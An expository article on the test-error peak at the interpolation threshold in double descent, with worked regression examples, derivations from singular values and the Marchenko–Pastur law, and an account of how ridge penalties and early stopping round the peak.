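# The peak in test error at the interpolation threshold: its causes, its shape and its dependence on regularisation

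## What the interpolation peak is and how its shape is described

The interpolation peak is a local maximum in a model's error on new data. It appears at or near the point where the model is first flexible enough to fit its training data exactly. Smaller models and much larger ones trained on the same data often predict better. As the model grows, the error falls, rises to the peak and falls again, a pattern called double descent.

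The older textbook picture includes only the first fall and the rise in test error. A model that is too small misses real structure in the data, so its error is mostly bias, while one that is too large fits the accidents of its particular sample, so its error is mostly variance. Test error is therefore lowest at an intermediate size, and the curve is U-shaped. The decomposition into bias and variance still holds under double descent. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, the variance explodes near the point of exact fit and can shrink again beyond it.

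### A line through one, two and three points

Suppose the true relation between an input x and a label y is y = x, and each recorded label carries a small random error. The variance of that error is the label noise, σ². A straight line a + bx has p = 2 parameters. Its training error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the labels on the n samples used to fit it, and its test error is the same average on fresh samples from the same source. The excess test error is the test error minus the part due to random errors in the fresh labels, which no model can predict. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the parameters that minimise the average loss on the training data, usually plus a penalty.

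This example uses three samples: (1, 1.1), (1.1, 1.0) and (2, 2.0). The first label is 0.1 too high, the second is 0.1 too low, and the third is exact. The table shows the lines fitted to the first sample, to the first two and to all three, with each line's squared distance from the true value at x = 3.

| Samples used | p/n | Fitted line | Squared error at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.55 + 0.55x | 0.64 |
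| 2 | 1 | 2.1 − x | 15.2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.02 + 0.98x | 0.0007 |
| 2, with a ridge penalty of λ = 0.01 | 1 | 0.67 + 0.36x | 1.6 |

With two samples, exactly one line has zero training error. The two label errors differ by 0.2 and the inputs by only 0.1, so the fitted slope is off by 2, at −1 instead of +1. With a third sample, the line generally can't fit every point exactly, and most of the error disappears. The first two inputs in this example were deliberately placed unusually close together, but random samples also contain such near-coincidences, and they dominate the average error when the number of samples n equals the number of parameters p.

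With one sample, infinitely many lines have zero training error, so the procedure needs a rule for choosing one. The usual choice is the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared parameters, here a = b = 0.55. This line is a poor estimate, but its parameters cannot be large, because fitting a single label of ordinary size never requires large parameters.

The last row of the table shows ridge regression, which minimises

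(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)² + λ(a² + b²).

The ridge penalty λ controls how strongly large parameters are penalised. Even at λ = 0.01, the line no longer fits the two training labels exactly, missing them by about 0.07 and 0.06, but the error at x = 3 falls by a factor of nearly ten. As λ goes to zero, the ridge solution becomes the minimum-norm interpolator. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) developed the theory of linear regression that is the standard reference for the peak. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, they point out that gradient descent, a common training method, also reaches this interpolator when the squared loss has no penalty.

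A larger model can fit the training data in more ways, so the minimum-norm rule can choose a solution with a smaller norm. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) passed curves through ten data points, building each curve as a sum of randomly chosen bent lines. The rescaled norm of the parameters was about 695 with 40 bent lines and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 was visibly smoother. Both curves fit all ten points, so their training error is the same.

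### Where the threshold lies

The interpolation threshold is the ratio of model size to sample size at which the training error can first reach zero. Hastie and colleagues write this ratio as γ = p/n, where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of samples. In their model the threshold is γ = 1, and the model is underparameterised below it and overparameterised above it.

For a linear model with one output and no redundant features, the threshold is where the number of parameters, p, equals the number of samples, n. A model with K outputs has K numbers to match for every sample, so the threshold moves to about p = Kn. Belkin and colleagues saw this in a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes. The threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units in their design. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width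 Neural Networks* (2022) shows, with an example from linear regression, that duplicated or linearly dependent features can also shift the threshold, putting it almost anywhere on an axis that counts raw parameters.

No such count is available for deep networks, so experimenters have to locate the threshold by training. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, started with large networks and shrank them until training no longer reached zero loss. The critical size at which this happened grew in proportion to the number of samples on random data, but was much smaller and grew more slowly on digit images. A peak away from p = n in a trained network is therefore not an anomaly, and the sensible check is whether it occurs where the training error vanishes.

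### Adding parameters or adding samples

Enlarging the model on fixed data crosses the threshold along what Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, call a feature curve. Adding data to a fixed model crosses it along a learning curve. Adding parameters raises γ and adding samples lowers it, so the overparameterised side is on the right of a feature curve and on the left of a learning curve. The table above is a learning curve with three points, and its peak means that going from one sample to two made the prediction worse.

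If the error depends only on γ, the two curves are the same curve read in opposite directions. This is often true in theoretical work, which usually takes the proportional limit, where n and p grow without bound at a fixed ratio. It fails when new parameters also bring new information. Hastie and colleagues study a case where the model receives only some of the inputs that determine the label. Each added feature can then reduce the bias as well as change the variance, but adding samples does not reduce the bias in this way.

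The reversal is easy to miss because the same symbol can stand for either ratio. In statistical physics, α usually denotes the ratio on the horizontal axis. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) uses α for samples divided by features, but Viering and Loog (2021) use it for features divided by samples.

Whether a peak is symmetric also depends on the axis, so a description of its asymmetry must name the axis. For least squares without a penalty, with independent features of equal variance, the part of the excess test error that comes from label noise takes equal values at γ and 1/γ in the proportional limit. For example, it equals σ² at both γ = 1/2 and γ = 2. The two sides of this curve are therefore mirror images on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis of γ, the curve reaches σ² half a unit to the left of the threshold and a full unit to the right,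 so the underparameterised side is steeper. If the same values are plotted against n/p, the overparameterised side is steeper.

If the peak is a sharp point of finite height, any smooth change of axis multiplies the slopes on both sides by the same factor. The ratio of the slopes therefore stays the same, except that reversing the axis swaps the sides. An asymmetry right at the tip is thus a property of the model, but an asymmetry further out may come from the choice of plot.

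Whether the peak is visible also depends on which measure of test performance is plotted. *Asymptotic generalization error of a single-layer graph convolutional network* (2024) studies a model that classifies the nodes of a network such as a citation graph. With weak regularisation, the model's test loss diverges at the threshold, but its test accuracy has only an inflexion point. The loss depends on how far wrong each prediction is, whereas accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary it falls.

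### Divergence, cusp and rounded peak

Authors in this literature have used the word "cusp" for three different kinds of maximum. A divergence has infinite height, as when the error behaves like 1/|γ − 1| near the threshold. A cusp in the strict sense is finite but has a sharp point, like the top of 1 − |γ − 1|, where the slope jumps from positive to negative. A rounded peak is finite and smooth, and its slope passes through zero.

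Hastie and colleagues prove that the test error of unregularised least squares diverges as γ approaches 1. Spigler and colleagues use "cusp" both for the finite maximum they measured in trained networks and for the regression results of Hastie and colleagues, which are infinite at the threshold. Viering and Loog write that the maximum of a learning curve comes "typically in the form of a cusp". This loose use of the word can hide a difference in mechanism. In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019), the cusp of a deep network occurs with a diverging norm of the function that the network computes. The perceptron, a classifier with no hidden layer, also has a cusp, but the theory generally holds its norm fixed, so the norm cannot diverge.

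Measured curves rarely show whether the peak is infinite or merely tall. The function 1/√((γ − 1)² + 0.01²) is smooth and never exceeds 100, yet at γ = 1.1 it differs from the diverging 1/|γ − 1| by only half a per cent. An experimenter who varies the model size in steps of ten per cent could tell them apart only at γ = 1, but any experiment returns a finite number there. Determining which shape is present requires theory, or measuring how the maximum grows as n and p increase together.

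Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, list the interpolation threshold as a phase-transition point marked by "diverging estimator variance". This is correct for least squares without a penalty, but not for every estimator with a peak, because a penalty or a different loss can keep the maximum finite.

### From peaking to double descent

The peak was observed long before it got its present name. Loog and colleagues trace it to 1989, when Vallet and co-workers trained classifiers on artificial data using minimum-norm linear regression, then known as the pseudo-inverse solution. They found a learning curve with two descents and reported that regularisation helped. A year later, Opper and co-workers gave what Loog and colleagues consider the first theoretical result, which showed that in certain settings, with infinitely many features, the pseudo-inverse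 solution improves as soon as the ratio of samples to features moves away from 1. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* notes that a 1993 review by Watkin, Rau and Biehl shows the same behaviour.

Researchers in pattern recognition studied the effect separately. In 1998 Raudys and Duin analysed it for finite samples and traced it to small, badly estimated eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which the classifier has to invert. In 2000 Duin plotted error against the number of features on real data and got curves much like the later ones. He and Skurichina also showed that adding purely random features could improve a classifier at p = n. Researchers in the field called the effect "peaking", which is confusing because the term also covers the ordinary U-shaped curve of error against the number of features, where performance peaks at a moderate number.

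Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, who coined the name "double descent", fitted linear combinations of random wave-shaped features to 10,000 digit images in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (2019). At 10,000 features the model had no predictive ability. With more features, the test error fell below its lowest value on the underparameterised side, and the norm of the coefficients also fell. They found similar curves for small neural networks and for random forests, which average many decision trees.

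They also suggested that statisticians might have overlooked the behaviour because classical work used small, fixed sets of features, nonparametric work nearly always used regularisation, and the peak occupies a narrow range of model sizes that a coarse search can miss. Loog and colleagues replied to that suggestion in a letter. Their letter is plainly right about the history, at least for minimum-norm linear classifiers. They also concede that the 2019 results go well beyond those classifiers, and this wider range of models made the curve a subject for deep learning.

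Most of that early work concerned the pseudo-inverse solution, and theorists came to expect the diverging peak of least squares. In *Inductive Bias and Spectral Properties of Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) derived a different shape for a simplified attention layer, the component of a language model that weighs the words of a text against one another. At weak regularisation, the test error plotted against the sample ratio α = n/d², where d is the number of coordinates representing each word, has a "non-symmetric interpolation peak, distinct from the usual cusp-like shape".

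## Least squares without regularisation: why the error diverges

Boncoraglio and colleagues distinguish the peak of their attention layer from the usual one, which is the peak of least squares without a penalty. The error curve for least squares has an exact formula in the proportional limit, so we can work out the cause of the peak, the steepness of each side and the source of any asymmetry separately.

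The training inputs form a matrix X with one row for each of the n samples and one column for each of the p features. The labels are y = Xβ + ε, where β holds the true parameters and ε holds the label errors, which are independent with variance σ². This model is well-specified, meaning that the true rule uses exactly the model's features.

### How small singular values amplify label noise

Any matrix splits into a sum X = Σₖ sₖuₖvₖᵀ with at most min(n, p) terms. The vₖ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of inputs, and the uₖ are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per sample. The singular value sₖ measures how far the training inputs spread along vₖ: its square is the sum of their squared components in that direction. In these terms the minimum-norm solution, which is ordinary least squares when p ≤ n, is

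β̂ = Σₖ (uₖ·y / sₖ) vₖ.

McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, derives the peak from this formula. Substituting Xβ + ε for y leaves a noise-free part plus an error, Σₖ (uₖ·ε / sₖ) vₖ. Every uₖ·ε has the same variance σ², so all directions start with equal noise, and the division by sₖ makes it unequal. A new input x has a component x·vₖ in each direction, and the noise gives its prediction a variance of

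σ² Σₖ (x·vₖ)² / sₖ².

One tiny singular value is enough to make this sum huge, unless x happens to be nearly perpendicular to the corresponding vₖ.

The line through the two samples (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) is a worked example. Its matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), where the first column belongs to the intercept, and its singular values are 2.05 and 0.049. The smaller one has the right singular vector v = (0.72, −0.69). Moving the parameters along v raises the intercept and lowers the slope by a similar amount, which hardly changes the height of the line near x = 1. The label errors ε = (0.1, −0.1) lie almost entirely along the corresponding left singular vector u, with u·ε = 0.141. Dividing by 0.049 gives a parameter error of 2.9 along v, so the fitted intercept is 2.1 too high and the slope is 2.0 too low.

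The two training inputs have components of only 0.035 and −0.034 along v. Multiplying these by 2.9 gives the two label errors, so the line passes through both points. An input at x = 3 has a component of −1.34, so the prediction there is off by 3.9.

The worst case lies at p = n because of a general property of matrices. By McKelvey's theorem, adding a feature never raises the smallest singular value when p < n and never lowers it when p ≥ n. The same holds for adding samples, with n and p exchanged. In the line example, the smallest singular value is 1.41 with one sample, 0.049 with two and 0.45 with three.

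The theorem identifies where the smallest singular value is lowest for any matrix, random or not, but does not imply that it is small there. McKelvey constructs a case where it stays large. The inputs are ten evenly spaced points, and the features are complex exponentials whose frequencies are multiples of one tenth. The columns of X are then perpendicular and equally long, so every singular value is √10. At p = n = 10, the noise in any prediction has variance σ², the same as the noise in a single label. The error therefore diverges only if the inputs' feature vectors all have very small components along some direction, which happens with random inputs.

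Suppose the features are independent with mean zero and variance 1, and that p ≥ n. To fit the error in one label without changing the fit to the others, the parameters must move at right angles to the other n − 1 inputs. Let hᵢ be the length of the component of input xᵢ at right angles to all the others. A label error εᵢ then requires a move of length |εᵢ|/hᵢ, and the expected squared length of the noise in β̂ is exactly σ² Σᵢ 1/hᵢ².

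The other inputs span n − 1 of the p dimensions, so hᵢ², the squared length of the part of xᵢ orthogonal to them, averages p − n + 1. With p = 2n, this is about half the squared length of xᵢ. With p = n, it averages only 1, while the squared length of xᵢ is about n. Below the threshold, the same count applies to the columns of X, so the part of a feature's column orthogonal to the other columns has an average squared length of n − p + 1. When this is small, the feature is nearly a linear combination of the others, and the data barely determine its coefficient.

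### The Marchenko–Pastur law

These averages only suggest the size of the noise, because the average of 1/hᵢ² is larger than one over the average of hᵢ². The exact value in the proportional limit comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law, a theorem about the singular values of large random matrices. Write μ = s²/n for the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n, the sample covariance matrix. If the entries of X are independent with mean zero and variance 1, the distribution of these eigenvalues approaches the density

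√((μ₊ − μ)(μ − μ₋)) / (2πγμ)

between μ₋ = (1 − √γ)² and μ₊ = (1 + √γ)². For γ > 1, a further share of 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. They belong to directions in which the training inputs have no extent at all. The minimum-norm solution has no component there, so these directions contribute no noise.

A new input has an average squared component of 1 in every direction, so the noise part of the test error is σ² Σₖ 1/sₖ². The Marchenko–Pastur law replaces the random singular values with a fixed curve, so this sum becomes σ²γ times the integral of 1/μ over the nonzero eigenvalues. The integral equals 1/(1 − γ) below the threshold and 1/(γ(γ − 1)) above it.

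The law also explains how fast the error diverges. The lower edge μ₋ falls from 0.086 at γ = 0.5 to 0.0026 at γ = 0.9, and reaches zero at γ = 1. Near the threshold it is about (1 − γ)²/4, so 1/μ in the directions with the smallest μ grows as 1/(1 − γ)². The total error grows more slowly, as 1/|1 − γ|, because the share of directions with μ this small shrinks in proportion to |1 − γ|.

### The error curve and its symmetry

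Hastie and colleagues prove that, in the proportional limit, the excess test error of the minimum-norm solution is

- σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,
- r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1,

where r² = ‖β‖² is the signal strength. Their theorem requires independent, identically distributed features with mean zero, variance 1 and a finite moment slightly above the fourth, but they need not be Gaussian. This is the isotropic case, in which no direction of the input space is special.

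The term r²(1 − 1/γ) is the bias. When p > n, the minimum-norm solution lies in the n-dimensional space that the training inputs span. On average, that space contains a fraction n/p of the squared length of β, and the solution misses the rest. Below the threshold, the inputs span all p dimensions, so there is no bias.

The following values are for σ² = r² = 1.

| γ | Noise term | Bias term | Excess test error |
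|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 | 9 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 1.01 |

The two terms in the noise column are again mirror images in log γ, because both equal σ²/(e^|t| − 1) with t = ln γ. This symmetry arises because X and its transpose have the same singular values, and transposing a matrix of independent, identically distributed entries only exchanges n and p. The bias appears only above the threshold, so it alone makes the curve asymmetric on a logarithmic axis.

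Close to the threshold, the bias contributes little to the error. It starts from zero at γ = 1 and rises with slope r², while the noise term grows as σ²/|1 − γ| on both sides. On a linear axis, the noise term at γ = 1 + δ exceeds the one at γ = 1 − δ by exactly σ², which is negligible once both are large. The two sides of the divergence therefore match closely on both linear and logarithmic axes, and its size depends on the label noise, not the signal.

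The norm of the solution diverges in the same way. Hastie and colleagues give its squared value as r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) above it.

The strength of the signal affects how wide the peak is in practice. A natural baseline is a model that ignores the data and sets every parameter to zero, which has an excess error of r². Least squares does worse than this baseline once γ exceeds r²/(r² + σ²). Above the threshold it does better again only if r² > σ², and then only for γ above r²/(r² − σ²). For r² = 5σ², least squares does worse than the baseline when γ is between 0.83 and 1.25. For r² = σ², it does worse at every γ above 0.5.

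The second descent is also modest in this model. With r² = 5σ², the error falls to about 3.5σ² near γ = 1.8 and then climbs towards 5σ², but it can be much lower below the threshold. The isotropic model thus explains the peak well, but not why very large models often predict best.

Correlation between features affects the error only above the threshold. Below it, σ²γ/(1 − γ) holds for any covariance matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is bounded away from zero, because a linear change of features does not alter the predictions of ordinary least squares. Above the threshold, the noise term depends on the covariance, and the bias also depends on how β aligns with the high-variance directions. In one case that Hastie and colleagues analyse, where the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, the error can keep falling as γ tends to infinity.

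Correlated data can therefore add to the asymmetry away from the threshold, but not at the divergence. As γ falls to 1 in the general formula, the bias vanishes and the noise term again approaches σ²/(γ − 1) for any covariance.

### What removes the peak

Without label noise, the isotropic curve has no peak. The excess error is zero up to γ = 1 and r²(1 − 1/γ) beyond it, so the curve has only a kink at the threshold. In this case uₖ·y equals sₖ(vₖ·β), and dividing by sₖ recovers vₖ·β exactly, however small sₖ is. This exact recovery requires a well-specified model. Any part of the true rule that the features cannot express disturbs the fit much as label noise does, and some random-feature models have a peak even with noiseless labels.

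The peak also disappears if the test inputs are the training inputs and only the labels are drawn afresh, which statisticians call a fixed design. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) prove in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that a second descent is then impossible among interpolating models. Every such model predicts the training label yᵢ at xᵢ, so they all have the same error. The proof does not require linearity, so it also covers trees and neural networks.

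Curth (2024) points out in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* that this common error is 2σ² for squared loss. Half comes from the noise in the old label and half from the noise in the new one, so the excess error is σ² throughout the overparameterised range. Below the threshold, the noise term of least squares is σ²p/n, so it rises linearly to σ² at γ = 1 and stays there.

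Small singular values inflate the error on new inputs but not the average error on the training inputs. The squared components of the training inputs along vₖ add up to sₖ², which cancels the factor 1/sₖ² in the variance, so each direction contributes σ²/n to the average error whatever its singular value. Curth illustrates the contrast with a linear regression on 100 samples, where only the first 50 features affect the label. As the number of features grows, the error on new inputs follows a double descent curve, while the error on the training inputs follows a U-shape up to the threshold and is flat afterwards.

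Both works offer this as one reason classical statisticians did not report double descent, since much of their theory of bias and variance concerned error at the training inputs. The early history fits this explanation, because the physicists and pattern-recognition researchers who did find the peak were interested in how a classifier performs on new inputs.

Curth and colleagues also argue that the peak need not occur at p = n. They show that minimum-norm regression with p > n is equivalent to finding the n directions vₖ without using the labels and then fitting n coefficients. In experiments on 10,000 digit images, they kept fewer than n of these directions while continuing to add features, and the peak moved or vanished depending on how many they kept. This is compatible with the singular-value mechanism, because leaving out the weakest directions removes the smallest singular values before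 the fit divides by them.

Their second proposal is less convincing as an explanation of the peak in least squares. They replace p on the horizontal axis with an effective number of parameters, computed from the squared weights of the training labels in predictions on new inputs. Plotted this way, the double descent curves fold back into U-shapes. But for least squares, this effective number is the noise term multiplied by n/σ². In the isotropic model, it equals 9n at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 1/0.9. The new axis is therefore proportional to the quantity that produces the peak, so some folding is inevitable.

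### Zeros in the data matrix: several peaks

The isotropic curve has a single peak because every sample varies in every feature. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its samples are Gaussian but can have different covariances, and some have no variance in some directions. After a suitable rotation, the entries of X are independent, and their variances form an n × p table. The positions of the zeros in this table determine where the noise term diverges.

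In the simplest case, only a fraction θ of the features vary, and the rest are zero in every sample. These constant features add parameters without helping the fit, so the peak moves to γ = 1/θ, which is γ = 2 if half of the features vary.

The test error can have two peaks if the data split into two separate blocks. Suppose that half of the samples vary only in the first third of the features and the other half only in the remaining two thirds. The regression then splits into two independent ones. The second has as many features as samples when 2p/3 = n/2, at γ = 0.75, and the first when p/3 = n/2, at γ = 1.5, so the error peaks at both values. At γ = 1, where the error for isotropic features is infinite, the noise term is only 2.5σ² if the nonzero variances are equal within each block. The peak at γ = 0.75 is below the interpolation threshold, because the model can fit only half of the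 samples exactly at that point.

For overlapping blocks, Huang and colleagues draw a graph that links each sample to the features in which it varies. They then pair linked samples and features, using each at most once. Roughly, the noise term diverges at values of γ where the pairing leaves no sample or feature unpaired in some part of the graph. The simplest example is a square block, which has as many samples as features.

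If all the covariances are positive definite and share the same principal directions, the only peak is at γ = 1, however much the variances differ. Huang and colleagues conjecture that this also holds when the principal directions differ. Their main theorem concerns a ridge penalty that shrinks slowly to zero as n grows. They expect the same limit with no penalty, but have not proved it.

Data augmentation, a common practice that adds altered copies of the training samples, can have the same effect as such a pattern of zeros because the copies depend on each other. Huang and colleagues took 100 samples and made five copies of each, randomly permuting the features within blocks of two or three. The test error had additional peaks, whereas without augmentation it had only one. They also found two peaks after pooling real gene-expression data with synthetic data from a generative network, which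 can vary in far fewer directions than real data.

### A lower bound for almost any features

The theory so far assumes a particular kind of randomness in the features. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proves a bound that needs much less. For any finite n and p, the noise term, averaged over training sets, is at least

- σ²p/(n + 1 − p) for p ≤ n,
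- σ²n/(p + 1 − n) for p ≥ n.

The bound requires the samples to be independent draws from one distribution, with label variance of at least σ² at every input. The features must have finite second moments, and X must have full rank with probability one, but the features may otherwise depend on one another in any way. The bound covers polynomial features, random Fourier features and the last layer of a random deep network with a smooth activation function such as tanh. It does not cover every random network with ReLU activations. Because ReLU is linear for positive inputs, such a network can act as a linear map with positive probability, and X may then lack full rank.

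The overparameterised half of the bound follows from the lengths hᵢ introduced above. If the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, hᵢ² averages p + 1 − n whatever their distribution, because each sample is independent of the others. The average of 1/hᵢ² is therefore at least 1/(p + 1 − n), and summing over the n samples gives the bound. Correlations between the features can only raise the noise term further above this bound.

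At p = n the bound equals σ²n, which grows without limit as n increases, so the error diverges for any features that meet the conditions. In the proportional limit, the bound becomes σ²γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and σ²/(γ − 1) above it. These equal the isotropic noise terms, so no higher bound could hold for all features in that limit.

The bound is less informative about the shape of the peak. The bound stays the same when n and p are swapped, but the error only has to lie above it and need not be symmetric. For features spread uniformly over a sphere, Holzmüller's numerical results strongly suggest that the error is not exactly symmetric. The bound also does not rule out further peaks or set an upper limit on the error.

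The bound is probably too low at the threshold itself. With Gaussian features, the average noise term at p = n is infinite for every n, whereas the bound is finite, and Holzmüller accepts that it presumably misses the full height of the peak. The bound also requires X to have full rank. In the example with two separate blocks, X does not have full rank at γ = 1, so the noise term can stay at 2.5σ² there. The bound applies only to fits without a penalty. A ridge penalty replaces the factor 1/s with one that stays bounded as s goes to zero, so the peak becomes finite and rounded.

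## Ridge regression: how the penalty lowers and rounds the peak

In matrix notation, ridge regression minimises

‖y − Xβ‖²/n + λ‖β‖².

Its solution uses the same directions as the minimum-norm solution, with a different factor for each one:

β̂ = Σₖ (uₖ·y) sₖ/(sₖ² + nλ) vₖ.

The penalty adds nλ to each squared singular value in the denominator of the minimum-norm factor 1/sₖ = sₖ/sₖ², giving sₖ/(sₖ² + nλ). This changes the factor very little where sₖ² is much larger than nλ. As sₖ approaches zero, the factor goes to zero instead of infinity, and its maximum is 1/(2√(nλ)), at sₖ = √(nλ). *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) sums the loss over the samples instead of averaging it, so its penalty adds λ to each squared singular value. With the averaged loss used here, the penalty adds λ to each eigenvalue μ = s²/n of the sample covariance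 matrix.

For the line through (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0), a penalty with λ = 0.01 reduces the factor for the direction with the smaller singular value from about 20 to 2.2, and the parameter error due to noise from 2.9 to 0.31. But the penalty also shrinks the true parameters' component in this direction to about a tenth of its size, which adds an error of 0.62. The total error is about 0.9, less than a third of the original.

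### Height, width and position of the peak

For independent features with variance 1, a direction with eigenvalue μ contributes σ²μ/(n(μ + λ)²) to the noise term. Averaging this over the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the noise term in the proportional limit:

V = (σ²/2) [(1 + γ + λ)/√((1 − γ)² + 2λ(1 + γ) + λ²) − 1].

At λ = 0 this reduces to the noise term of least squares. Near the threshold and for small λ, the numerator is close to 2 and the square root is close to √((1 − γ)² + 4λ). The −1 matters little when the peak is tall, so

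V ≈ σ²/√((1 − γ)² + 4λ).

This expression reaches its maximum, σ²/(2√λ), at γ = 1. It falls to half that value where |1 − γ| = √(12λ), so the width of the peak is proportional to √λ. It is symmetric about γ = 1 and has zero slope there, so the peak is rounded for every positive λ.

The square root comes from the number of small eigenvalues. At γ = 1 the Marchenko–Pastur density near zero is about 1/(π√μ), so about 2√λ/π of the eigenvalues are below λ. The penalty limits each direction's contribution to σ²/(4nλ), and only on the order of n√λ directions come close to that limit, so their contributions add up to order σ²/√λ.

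The table compares this approximation with the exact values at γ = 1, for σ² = 1 and signal strength r² = 1.

| λ | σ²/(2√λ) | Exact noise term | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 49.5 | 0.005 |

The neglected −1 accounts for the difference of 0.5 in the last two rows. At λ = 1 the approximation fails, and bias makes up most of the error.

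A weak penalty acts almost entirely at the peak. With λ = 0.0001, the error at γ = 1 falls from infinity to 49.5, but the noise term at γ = 0.9 falls only from 9 to 8.8. With λ = 0.01, the noise term at γ = 0.9 falls to 3.9, because that point now lies well inside the rounded region.

The penalty moves the maximum of the noise term from γ = 1 to exactly γ = 1 + λ, slightly into the overparameterised side. Replacing γ by (1 + λ)²/γ leaves V unchanged, so the noise term is still exactly symmetric about its maximum on a logarithmic axis. Any asymmetry in the test error on that axis therefore comes from the bias, as in least squares.

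### Correlated inputs and the effective penalty κ

Real features have unequal variances and depend on one another. *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression* (Kamisoyama, Nagano and Terashi, 2026) studies such a case. The method encodes each input in the state of a quantum circuit and applies ordinary ridge regression to the numbers that describe the state. These features are far from independent.

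Let ξⱼ be the variance of the features along their j-th principal direction. The effective penalty κ is the positive solution of

(1/n) Σⱼ ξⱼ/(ξⱼ + κ) + λ/κ = 1.

The effective penalty κ measures how strongly the fit shrinks the signal. With unlimited data, a penalty of κ would multiply the true parameter in direction j by ξⱼ/(ξⱼ + κ). A fit to n random samples with the smaller penalty λ shrinks it by the same factor, averaged over the random training inputs.

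The noise term then depends on a single number,

η = (1/n) Σⱼ ξⱼ²/(ξⱼ + κ)²,

and equals σ²η/(1 − η). The number η is always below 1 when λ is positive. It counts the directions that the model effectively fits, as a fraction of the sample size, and the peak appears where this fraction comes close to 1.

The behaviour of κ as λ goes to zero explains why test error peaks only at the threshold. For p < n, κ also goes to zero, but η goes to γ, which is below 1. For p > n, κ stays positive, and for isotropic features with variance 1 it tends to γ − 1. The minimum-norm solution therefore behaves as if it had a penalty, even though λ is zero, and this keeps η below 1. At p = n, κ goes to zero and there are enough parameters for η to reach 1.

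For small λ at p = n, Kamisoyama and colleagues find that κ is about √(λ/c), where c is the average of 1/ξⱼ. The noise term is then about

σ²/(2√(cλ)).

Correlation changes the constant but not the exponent. If the average variance is 1, c is at least 1, so unequal variances lower the peak at a given λ. For example, if half the directions have variance 1.9 and half have variance 0.1, the noise term at the threshold with λ = 0.0001 is 21.7σ², compared with 49.5σ² for equal variances. The penalty suppresses the low-variance directions first because they have the smallest singular values.

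This power law holds only when κ is well below the smallest variance. If the data have a long tail of very small variances, this requires an extremely small λ, and at larger λ a plot of peak height against λ can have a different slope. The theorem covers only fixed positive λ as n and p grow together, and features that are sufficiently smooth functions of Gaussian noise. The small-λ result describes the limiting formula at fixed n and p, so it does not establish what happens if λ shrinks while n grows.

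The effective penalty also explains a second peak in an experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues. They used 30 Gaussian features, 15 with variance 10 and 15 with variance 1, and labels that depended almost entirely on one of the low-variance features. With λ = 0, the test error peaked near n = 15 as well as at n = 30. At n = 15 the equation for κ still gives κ = √10 ≈ 3.2. The 15 low-variance features absorb part of the fit and act as a penalty on the high-variance features, so the earlier peak is low and rounded. At n = 30 the effective penalty is zero, and the error diverges.

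### Training time as a second cut-off

Gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution only in the limit of infinite training time. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, calculate the error during training for isotropic linear regression in the proportional limit. They treat the threshold as a phase transition, an abrupt change of behaviour like the one a magnet undergoes at its critical temperature.

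With no penalty, they find that the test error near the threshold follows

(σ²/|1 − γ|) F((1 − γ)²qt/4),

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate and q is the fraction of samples in each update. The function F rises from 0 towards 1 and is the same on both sides of the threshold. Two critical exponents, the powers that govern behaviour near a transition, appear here. The final error grows as |1 − γ| to the power −1, and the time needed to reach it grows as |1 − γ| to the power −2. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 therefore multiplies the final noise error by about ten and the training time by about a hundred.

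At γ = 1 the error keeps growing with training time, as 0.66σ²√(qt), so training four times as long doubles the height of the peak. The cause is again the abundance of small eigenvalues. Gradient descent takes a time of about 1/(qμ) to fit a direction with eigenvalue μ, so by time t it has barely begun to fit the directions with μ below 1/(qt). Stopping at t thus limits the fit in roughly the same directions as a ridge penalty of order 1/(qt). If every update uses all the samples, early stopping and ridge regression give peaks of equal height when λ ≈ 0.57/t. A finite, rounded peak in an unpenalised model may therefore be due only to stopping training at a finite time.

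Li and Goldenfeld also add a ridge penalty, which they compare to an external magnetic field. Such a field makes a magnet's transition gradual. Similarly, the penalty replaces the divergence with a maximum proportional to λ^(−1/2), whose position shifts by an amount proportional to λ. For q = 1, their long-time formula near the threshold is the expression σ²/√((1 − γ)² + 4λ) derived above.

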